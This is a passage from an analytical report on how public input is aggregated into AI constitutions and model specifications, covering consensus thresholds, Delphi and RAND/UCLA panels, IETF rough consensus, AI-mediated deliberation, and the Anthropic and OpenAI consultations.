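Some of the tests are open to dispute. A chatbot that chose y over x would fail Bachmann and colleagues' majority test, but choosing x would fail any test based on total gain. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that a system that ignores everybody passes the equal-treatment test, and they doubt that equal treatment is always right when some people have more at stake. They haven't yet applied the tests to a real system. Once somebody has chosen a rule, the framework is useful for checking whether a system follows it.

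### A proportional set of statements

Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating the choice of an AI constitution as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method of this kind that can also write new statements. A large language model reads what participants have written, drafts statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. To produce k statements for n people, the process works as follows:

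1. Find the statement that some group of about n/k people would rate highest, judged by the group's least satisfied member.
2. Add it to the set, and set those people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until the set has k statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies what they call balanced justified representation. This means that the n people can be matched to the k statements, with about n/k people per statement, so that no group of at least n/k people is ignored. A group is ignored if all its members would rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all of them rate their own matched statement below that level. The proof assumes that the language model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement.

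When drafters choose the number of statements, they also set how large a minority must be for this guarantee to cover it. With ten people and three statements, a group needs at least four members, so the three tenants aren't covered. With four statements, three members are enough, but the guarantee can still be met when only one of the three tenants is matched to a statement they accept.

A later version of the paper reports an August 2024 test on abortion policy. One hundred US residents described their views, and the process produced five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements, along with five that the same language model had written from the same answers without the process.

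Fish and colleagues matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the simpler method. Both results are encouraging, but a difference of six people could be chance. The high ratings also depend on the matching, because the average across all ten statements and all raters was only 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 6. The statements therefore represented particular groups well but did not win general agreement.

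A list of opposing views is a good summary of public opinion, but it can't serve directly as a set of rules, because a law can't both allow and forbid the same thing. It could still help an AI developer who wants a model to present the main positions on a contested question. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), points out that a list with one statement for a view and one against can mislead readers if far more people hold one of the views, so it requires the space for each view to match its support.

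### What a consensus threshold assumes

Drafters often avoid choosing among these rules by asking for "consensus", but then they have to decide how much agreement is enough. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked 86 Americans to rate 228 proposals for reducing harms from AI in the news media. Raters scored their agreement with each proposal from 1 to 7. The researchers labelled a proposal "higher consensus" if the standard deviation of its scores was 1.5 or less, a threshold they chose because it was the average standard deviation.

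A threshold set at the average level of disagreement shows only how a proposal compares with the others. Many proposals would still count as "higher consensus" in a bitterly divided population, and many would still count as "lower consensus" if everyone's views moved closer together, because the average would fall too.

The standard deviation can also be the same for very different kinds of disagreement. It is 1.5 if half the raters give a proposal 7 and the other half give it a neutral 4, and also if 90% give it 7 and 10% give it 2. Nobody objects in the first case, but one rater in ten does in the second, and those raters may be the people the proposal would harm. If everybody gives a proposal 1, the standard deviation is 0, even though they all oppose it.

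Small samples add more uncertainty. Each proposal received about 16 ratings on average, so a true standard deviation of 1.5 could easily have been measured as anything from about 1.0 to 2.0. Some labels probably depended on who happened to rate the proposal.

Barnett and colleagues used the labels to show policymakers where to be careful, not to decide what to adopt, and they note that their sample was not representative. The labels are useful for that purpose. For example, "News publishers should limit the use of AI in journalism" had a high average priority (2.62 out of 3), but its agreement ratings had a standard deviation of 2.22. A policymaker who saw only the priority score would have missed the dispute. The same cutoff would need much stronger justification if it determined which rules entered a governing document.

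If stakeholders set the threshold themselves, the majority can still choose one that lets it win. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians to set the standards that an AI system must meet before deployment, which limits the influence of extreme proposals. But if seven homeowners propose that a statement should need 50% support and three tenants propose 80%, the median is 50%, and A passes with its 70%.

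Drafters can instead base the threshold on how much harm a mistake would do. A rule that could make people lose their homes should need more support from those people than a rule about the wording of a form. Drafters should set the threshold before they see the ratings, and publish which statements would have had a different result if the threshold had been slightly higher or lower.

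## Consensus through repeated rating and redrafting

A threshold such as two-thirds support treats people's opinions and the wording of a rule as fixed. Other methods have people reconsider their ratings, rewrite the rule, or do both before the final decision. This can lead to wording that satisfies people who would have voted against the first draft. But agreement can also result from dissenters giving up, leaving, or accepting a text too vague to object to.

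### The Delphi method

The Delphi method replaces a meeting with several rounds of anonymous surveys. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, designed it so that the most confident or senior expert couldn't push the others into agreeing. It usually works like this:

1. Each rater scores the statements alone.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the scores, often the median, and asks people with unusual scores for their reasons.
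3. Everyone scores the statements again. The rounds continue until the raters agree or their scores stop changing.

In a Delphi survey on statement A, the three tenants could explain why they reject it, and the homeowners would read the reasons without knowing who wrote them. A majority vote doesn't give the tenants that opportunity. But if the survey summary shows that seven people in ten accept A, each tenant still learns that most people disagree with them, and may switch because of the count rather than any argument.

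*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* explains that Delphi studies use "consensus" to mean either that raters agree with a statement or that they agree with one another. If all ten stakeholders reject a statement, they have a consensus only in the second sense. Some studies also check whether scores are stable between rounds, but stable scores can still be far apart. For example, seven stakeholders could accept a statement and three reject it in every round.

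The required level of agreement varies too. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* covers 287 studies, of which 81% defined consensus as a percentage, usually 70%, 75% or 80%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* cites a review in which the cut-off ranged from 20% to 100%. In that review and two others, fewer than half of the studies had defined consensus in advance, and a team that waits can choose a cut-off to suit the scores.

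Some teams limit dissent as well as requiring support. *A new trial monitoring plan (TMP) template for clinical trials* required at least 70% of participants to consider an item critical and fewer than 15% to consider it unimportant. A similar rule for the ten stakeholders would reject both A and B, because 30% of them oppose each one. It would protect the tenants from A but also block B, which most members of both groups accept.

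### Measuring disagreement in medical panels

In the 1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi for medicine. Clinical trials rarely cover every combination of symptoms and test results that doctors see, so the RAND/UCLA method combines the available evidence with experts' judgement. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how it works.

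Panellists receive a review of the research and a list of detailed patient descriptions. For each description, they rate a treatment from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They do this alone at first, then meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each panellist sees their own ratings beside the distribution of everyone's. The panellists discuss the largest disagreements, can rewrite the descriptions, and then individually rate everything again.

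The moderator doesn't try to force a consensus. The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from ratings that differ because a panelist was tired or misread the description. A median rating of 7 to 9 makes the treatment "appropriate" and a median of 1 to 3 makes it "inappropriate". A treatment is "uncertain" if its median falls in between, or if the panel disagrees on it, whatever the median.

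A disagreement index can decide whether the panel disagrees. It uses the 30th and 70th percentiles, the points below which about 30% and 70% of the ratings fall:

disagreement index = (70th percentile − 30th percentile) / (2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry)

Asymmetry is the distance between 5, the middle of the scale, and the midpoint of the two percentiles. The panel disagrees if the index is above 1. If the percentiles are 3 and 8, the spread is 5, the midpoint is 5.5 and the asymmetry is 0.5. The denominator is 2.35 + 0.75 = 3.10, and the index is 5 / 3.10 = 1.61, so the panel disagrees.

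The formula allows more spread when the ratings lean towards one end of the scale. Percentiles of 3 and 7 give an index of 1.70, while percentiles of 5 and 9 give only 0.75, although the spread is 4 in both cases. The first index is higher because panellists are on opposite sides of the middle, whereas in the second case most of them lean the same way. A worked example in *Appendix 2*, a supplement to a study that used the method, has 28 ratings with a median of 2 and percentiles of 2 and 6. The spread of 4 is just above the permitted 3.85, so the raters have no consensus, even though the median alone would suggest a clear rejection.

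The index can miss a minority completely because it doesn't depend on how extreme the lowest and highest 30% of ratings are. If 29 raters in 100 give a rule a 2 and the other 71 give it an 8, the 30th and 70th percentiles are both 8 and the index is 0, the same as for unanimous support. With 31 raters at 2 and 69 at 8, the index is 2.55.

The ten stakeholders are right at this boundary. Suppose the seven homeowners rate A at 8 and the three tenants rate it at 2. Spreadsheets offer two common percentile formulas. One gives an index of 0.33, which indicates no disagreement, and the other gives 1.14, which indicates disagreement. Drafters who use the index should therefore specify the formula in advance and report each group's median separately.

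The method suits medicine partly because questions about benefits and harms are largely factual, so evidence can bring ratings closer together. A second round can also reveal that nurses and administrators interpret "promptly" differently. It is less likely to settle who should bear the burden of a rule, and panel members may still disagree after they understand each other.

### Answering objections at the IETF

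*Delphi*, an article on using the method in transplant medicine, defines consensus by how the group reaches it rather than by a percentage. The group must consider every comment fairly, tell each objector what it did about the objection and why, and then let people change their votes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, goes further and tries not to vote at all.

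The IETF aims for "rough consensus". Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282) that a working group must address every objection but doesn't have to accommodate it. The group can change the draft or give reasons why other considerations matter more. The chair then judges whether the group has really dealt with the issue, and the objector can appeal.

Suppose a hundred people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody responds to the warning, there is no rough consensus, however many people say the protocol is ready. But if an employee who has lost an argument recruits a hundred colleagues to object, and they only repeat a point the group has already answered, the chair can still declare rough consensus. This makes it hard to win by recruiting supporters, a tactic that can work under any method that counts them.

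Resnick suggests that chairs ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of whether everyone is happy with it. The question separates people who preferred another option from people who see a serious problem. A chair may also ask each side to hum, to find out which option to discuss first. The hum is meant to start a discussion, not settle it, but people may still hum because others do, and the order of the questions can affect the result.

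Rough consensus would require the homeowners to answer the tenants' reasons for rejecting statement A, but it is difficult to decide what counts as an answer. An IETF chair can ask whether a protocol meets its technical requirements, and "it works on your hardware too" may settle the matter. If the tenants say that A puts too much of the burden on them, the homeowners can reply that the burden is worth it, but the chair has no technical standard for judging that reply. A chair who owns a home might find it more convincing than one who rents. For questions of value, drafters need a chair whom both groups accept, or a separate decision rule for objections that remain.

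Resnick also rejects two kinds of compromise. In the first, objectors run out of energy and tell the majority to do what it wants. In the second, which he calls horse-trading, two sides drop their objections to each other's proposals, so both pass with their flaws. Giving in from exhaustion is as worrying in a housing consultation as in engineering. Horse-trading is easier to defend in housing, because if the homeowners accept C in return for the tenants accepting A, each group gets the rule it wants, and neither has necessarily overlooked a flaw. But a trade is only fair to the people who took part in it, so drafters should check whether it shifts a burden to somebody else.

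Resnick admits that IETF groups often fall short of these principles and let the majority win without considering minority concerns. The process also requires somebody to track and answer every objection, which is manageable for a few dozen engineers but much harder for thousands of residents.

### The Habermas Machine

AI systems can take over some of the drafting. A team led by Google DeepMind built one that writes a statement for a group, collects criticism and revises it. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Most groups had five members and followed these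 steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts that the group will see.
4. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
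5. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system writes new drafts that take the criticism into account, and the group ranks them.
6. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule ensures that near-identical drafts don't split the vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later discussion of the system, gives the Schulze method as an example. Under that method, a draft that beats every other draft head to head always wins. Seven people who prefer the same draft can therefore outvote three who dislike it. The voting rule gives a minority no protection, so that has to come from the drafts on offer and the round of criticism.

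The predictions in step 3 also need to be equally accurate for everyone. A language model may misread people who write in non-standard English, and then the system would in effect cast the wrong vote for them. Letting people rank the final drafts themselves limits the damage, but it can't bring back a draft the system has already discarded.

In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators, who were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer, about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. This small advantage over amateurs doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator. Outside judges saw no clear difference in whether the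 two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the paper's summary lists perceived fairness among the system's advantages.

The round of criticism had a clearer benefit. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a test in which some of the new drafts ignored the criticism. Groups ranked the drafts that used the criticism higher. This is probably the most useful finding for a governing document, since drafters can collect criticism and revise without any AI.

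People's own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers subtracted the minority's share from the majority's on each question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points, roughly as if one person in every fifth group had switched sides, turning a three-to-two split into four to one. Scores did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. Opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the process may matter more than the AI.

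### What happened to the minority

Tessler and colleagues converted the text of each statement into numbers to measure how far it leaned towards either side. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the statements revised after criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. The measure is rough, since it explained only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own positions, but it suggests that the revisions gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

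The participants' opinions moved the other way, shifting on average towards the majority's initial position. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not shift further, so repeated exposure to one side probably doesn't explain the shift. Some people may have found the majority's reasons better, and others may have gone along with what the system presented as the group's view, but the data are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

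The researchers repeated the process with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. After the discussions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so if a group starts with a false belief, its final statement may be well written but repeat that belief.

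A group statement may also take no position. Everyone might approve a text saying that "homeowners value stability, while tenants worry about cost", even though it doesn't specify a notice period. Participants may endorse a statement they partly disagree with because they think the process was fair. Drafters who use such a system should therefore ask people whether they accept the rule itself, as well as whether the text describes the group well.

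An AI system can also follow the majority by design. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained a model to count how many participants agree and disagree, then write a statement that follows the majority's position. On A, it would write a statement in favour. The result is easier to predict and check than the Habermas Machine's, but three tenants who explain their objections at length would have no more influence than three who click "reject".

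Gudiño-Rosero warns that statements designed to unite people can hide controversies that voters need to see. He suggests that such statements should give an explicit recommendation and list the remaining disagreements. Nobody has yet shown that people would accept this format as readily as a statement written only to unite them. Lazar and Manuali, who object to replacing fair procedures with AI tools, point out that summarising many views into one text is itself a way of deciding.

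### Agents that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write, rank and criticise. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving each person an AI agent that interviews them and then takes part in the discussion for them. The agents take turns to write one message each, while another AI system drafts and revises the policy. The process aims for a single policy, whereas generative social choice produces a set of statements for different parts of a population.

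The researchers asked 746 Americans to try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that represented invented people. In another, an agent spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Most participants preferred taking part themselves. Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6 when they joined the discussion, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when the single system wrote the policy.

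Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure matches the questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The agents closed about 58% of the gap when participants compared all three processes side by side, and about 40% based on ratings given during the discussions. The fairness result is stronger, since the difference between the agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

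Everyone else in the direct discussion was an AI agent, so these percentages also don't compare representation by an agent with discussion among people. Participants split about evenly when asked to compare being represented by an agent with talking to other humans. They generally thought that their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People have less chance to learn from a discussion they don't take part in, and participants changed their own budgets slightly less after the agents' discussion (by 13.9 percentage points on average) than after direct discussion (15.4).

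### Longer messages, more influence

The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented only simulated people. They measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched what its person wanted. If a person wants to give four priorities 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group gives each 25%, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

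An agent had more influence if its person told it to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Asking for specific numbers also helped, although exaggerating them helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did agents built on one company's model rather than another's. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no clear difference.

Some of these effects may be reasonable. A tenant who would lose their home has more to say than a homeowner who hardly cares, and less reason to compromise. But an agent's instructions don't show how much is at stake. If people discover that stubborn, long-winded agents do better, everyone has a reason to use one, and those who don't will lose influence. Drafters could limit the length of messages, give all agents the same model and randomise the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each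 agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, but they haven't tested this.

### Agreement without consent

Anthis and colleagues had started with open-ended policies. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, AI agents drafted rules for simulated people. Every discussion reached agreement in the earliest possible round, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the rules. The researchers then switched to fixed budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another, and found more disagreement.

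The early agreement is weak evidence that the policies were good. Written rules can be vague enough for everyone to accept, and language models may agree too readily when they play people with opposing interests. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI agents with different political positions drifted towards the model's tendencies during a debate. Drafters who test a rule on simulated tenants could be falsely reassured in the same way, so they should ask real tenants about specific trade-offs.

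Participants also drop out between rounds. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators* warns that a large number of rounds can tire them and cause many to leave, and it recommends two or three. If two of the three tenants quit before the second round of a survey on A, support rises from 70% to 88%, enough to pass an 80% threshold, even though nobody has changed their mind. The people who object most may be the most likely to leave, particularly if they think the drafters are ignoring them.

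A high threshold can increase the pressure to conform. If a group needs near-unanimity before it can act, the last few dissenters may give in to avoid holding everyone else up. In the final ratings, they look the same as people whom the discussion persuaded.

Drafters can check for this by collecting private ratings before the discussion, right after it and some weeks later. They should publish the results by group, along with how many people dropped out of each group and what the outcome would be with those people's last ratings included. They can also ask anyone who switched what changed their mind. A tenant who says that the new draft exempts people with disabilities is responding to a change in the rule, but if the reason is "everyone else wanted it", the drafters still need to answer the tenant's objection.

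## How public input has entered AI constitutions and model specifications

The companies that train AI models also write the rules for them. When such a company consults the public, it chooses the participants, the questions and the method for combining answers, and decides how much of the result to use. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their consultations for outsiders to trace how participants' views entered a text and which steps removed disagreement.

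### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it.

The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools could not match them by race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because participants in pilot runs without this filter were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The filter excluded people who had paid no attention to AI but may still be affected by it.

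Participants voted on Polis, starting with 21 statements from the organisers, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. The path from their contributions to the finished text had four stages:

| Stage | Who decided | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Participants | 1,127 statements |
| Moderation | Collective Intelligence Project | 275 statements |
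| Selection by score | Polis's formula, with a cut-off set by the researchers | 95 ideas |
| Merging and rewording | Researchers | 75 principles |

Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements, compared with about 45% in the 119 Polis consultations that Gelauff studied. They took out duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with the news. Removing duplicates loses little, but Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with some of the other decisions. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's earlier account of the project, gives the example of a rejected statement that would have restricted access for people with a criminal record.

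Participants cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 per person, although dividing the total votes by the number of participants gives 38. Either way, most people saw only a small share of the statements, and at most 14% of the cells in the final rating matrix contained a vote.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, which is the product of the two groups' estimated levels of agreement with each statement. To choose a cut-off, they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then selected public statements in descending order of score until those also contained 95 ideas. The lowest score selected was 0.723.

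To meet this threshold, a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. A statement with unanimous support in a group of 900 and 70% support in a group of 100 would fail, although 97% of all participants agreed with it. None of the three statements in the running example would pass, since the highest-scoring, B, scores only 0.40.

The researchers sensibly matched the length of Anthropic's text, because they wanted to compare two models trained on similar constitutions and didn't know whether the training method would work with a much longer one. But the number of ideas in a company's existing document is irrelevant to how much agreement a new rule should need. If Anthropic's constitution had contained 150 ideas, the public one would have included more contested statements.

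### Merging and rewording

Three people independently merged similar statements, then settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. Anthropic was unsure about this step because repeated ideas can show what many people care about, so keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. However, Polis doesn't show everyone the same statements, so some people may have submitted a duplicate only because they hadn't seen the original.

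The researchers also had to change the form of each statement. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model receives a principle and two answers to a prompt, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The researchers therefore changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Turning participants' statements into principles sometimes changed their meaning. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the moderators expanded into a full sentence about users. The corresponding principle in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* replaces this ban with a comparison of two answers, favouring the one "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". Huang and colleagues describe no final vote by participants on the new wording.

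### Disagreement that left no trace

The statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Leaving both out avoided taking sides, but the finished constitution still includes principles favoring answers that encourage the common good and answers that respect human autonomy. It doesn't rank them, so the model has to choose when they conflict, and a reader wouldn't know that participants had disagreed about which matters more.

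The high cut-off also let through principles that are too vague to reject, such as preferring answers that are "most acceptable" or "most worthwhile", or that have "the most good qualities". A more specific principle, to prefer answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, protects a minority and has wide support. A minority's request would not have passed if most people opposed it.

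Huang and colleagues conclude that participants generally agreed about how AI should behave. They measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of votes to agree and disagree. The median was 0.25, the value for a statement with 87.5% agreement and 12.5% disagreement. But this index doesn't account for groups, so it can't distinguish statement A from statement B. People may also agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

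The researchers chose not to break the results down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any group. These are good reasons, but without a breakdown, readers can't tell whether some demographic groups objected to principles that the two Polis groups accepted. The researchers published the anonymised votes, so others can repeat the analysis with a different cut-off or another model of disagreement.

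### The models trained on the public's principles

The researchers trained two versions of a small model from the Claude Instant family, one on the public constitution and the other on Anthropic's, and kept the other training data and settings the same. The two versions scored about the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was particularly large for disability.

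Human raters found the two versions about equally helpful. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a 22-point Elo gap in favour of Anthropic's constitution, which they call barely significant. Anthropic's earlier account reports no significant difference. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point gap means the higher-rated version wins about 53% of comparisons, so the difference would matter little in practice even if it is real.

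The models sometimes behaved differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the researchers had written prompts to bring out such differences, and they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced both the models and the style of constitution. They are reasonable evidence that changing the principles changes a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that public participation reduces bias, since a company could write the same principle about disability without public input.

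### OpenAI's survey of model behaviour

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices, rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. They didn't read or vote on the Model Spec itself. People who might find a long policy document difficult can still say which of four answers they prefer, but someone else then has to work out which rule would produce that answer.

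OpenAI first measured how far people's rankings differed from its existing rules by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but people differed from the model mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

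The 80% figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. Repeating the test without the Spec, or with a different set of rules, would show how much of the agreement comes from it.

An average agreement of 80% also doesn't show who disagreed. It could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or that one person in five disagreed with all of them. The first would suggest that a few rules are debatable, and the second that the document serves a group of people badly.

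### Turning rankings into rule changes

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written reasons supported the changes.

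The researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated process missed. But one researcher can't read the responses to a much larger survey as closely, so OpenAI would have to rely more on automation.

Selecting changes by how much they raise average agreement can also favour the majority. Like a majority vote, this test would treat A and B alike. OpenAI says it focused on preferences shared across participants. This should help if "shared" means shared between groups, but the company doesn't define the term.

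OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and set others aside as impractical or contrary to its principles. Reviewers considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation under a permissive rule. This is a good reason not to adopt survey results automatically. Someone ranking four answers about sexual content, for example, isn't choosing a policy that also has to protect children.

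OpenAI also makes the final decision on every disagreement in the review. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it left disagreement among participants for future research. It could have shown the proposals to a sample of participants, particularly those whose rankings the changes contradicted, and published their answers alongside its own reasons.

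OpenAI says that proposed changes were less likely to succeed the higher the rule ranked in the Spec's order of authority. The lower-ranking rules are mostly defaults, such as tone and style, which users and developers can override. Public input therefore has the most influence over rules that users can already change for themselves, and the least over the fixed limits. Those limits often protect people outside the conversation, which is a reason to keep them out of users' control, but they may also be the rules that people outside the company have the most reason to want a say in.

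### The long and short versions of CoVal

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to study why people prefer some answers to others. CoVal is a dataset of the criteria that participants rated and wrote. Each participant rated six prepared criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. Language models then filtered out unclear and irrelevant entries, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

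The full version keeps all these criteria, including ones that conflict. The core version has at most four per prompt. To make it, the researchers used a language model, with human review, to merge similar criteria and select the highest-rated ones that didn't conflict.

One prompt came from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women. In the full version, participants on average wanted the answer to object morally to discrimination, but also to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The core version includes neither criterion and tells the model to warn about legal risks, challenge sexist stereotypes, point out the benefits of hiring women and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men. These criteria are probably easier to apply, but they no longer show that participants differed on the tone they wanted.

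Compatible criteria can still be contentious. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one core criterion is that the model should avoid personal opinions, and another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. People who disagree about that moral claim would also disagree about whether affirming it is neutral.

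Even the full version no longer shows disagreement once the researchers turn it into a score. They weight each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, the average is 0 and the criterion has no effect, just as if every rater had been indifferent to it.

The same formula can give one person a lot of influence. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it. If they gave it 10, its weight is 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. This might preserve an important concern that nobody else thought of, or amplify a whim.

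### Why the two versions performed alike

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers to 140 of the prompts. The 982 raters, 685 from the original survey and 297 new participants from 31 countries, each ranked three answers per prompt. With either version, the higher-scoring answer was the one an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking, and the core version 76%.

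Averaging would produce the gap between 60% and 75%. If 70% of people prefer the more popular answer in each pair, a score that picks that answer 75% of the time will predict an individual's choice 60% of the time (0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%). The 75% figure measures how well the score matches a combined ranking, and many individuals disagree with that ranking.

The near-tie suggests that four criteria are enough to predict the average order of answers like these. The difference of one percentage point is too small to favour either version, because it amounts to about four of the 420 comparisons (140 prompts with three pairs each). The two versions also agreed on about 90% of pairs, so their results could not have differed by more than about ten points.

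Matching an average ranking is much weaker evidence that the core version represents minorities as well as the full version does. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Comparing it with an average ranking can't reveal that problem, because a list containing only the majority's criteria could match the ranking perfectly and still be wrong about every dissenter.

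The choice of answers also made it harder to detect a difference between the versions. For each prompt, the researchers started with the answer that the original participants had ranked highest, and the other two options were rewrites of it. The options therefore usually left out any answer that a minority preferred to the highest-ranked one. On the original survey, which offered a wider range of answers, the full version did slightly better, ordering 61% of pairs correctly against 58%. That comparison is not decisive either, because the participants had seen those answers before they wrote their criteria.

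A better test would measure how well each version predicts the choices of people who often disagree with the majority. Researchers could also compare results by country or by groups of people who gave similar rankings. Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for subgroups when preferences are split, and they released the data partly so that others could try different methods.

One option is an item-response model, which could estimate from the 2023 votes how strongly each principle divides people without first sorting them into two groups. None of the three projects used such a model to combine its ratings, and it is unclear whether the developers of any other published constitution have.

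### Claude's constitution in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. The earlier one was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains the company's reasons and relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list Anthropic employees and several Claude models among the authors and thank external reviewers.

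In the announcement of its constitution, Anthropic says that it sought feedback from outside experts and asked earlier Claude models for input, but it doesn't mention a public vote. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the acknowledgements name fifteen outside contributors, including two Catholic clergymen. Experts can explain their objections in more detail than voters who can only click "disagree". But fifteen invited people are not a representative sample of any population, and a reader of the constitution can't tell which of their objections Anthropic accepted.

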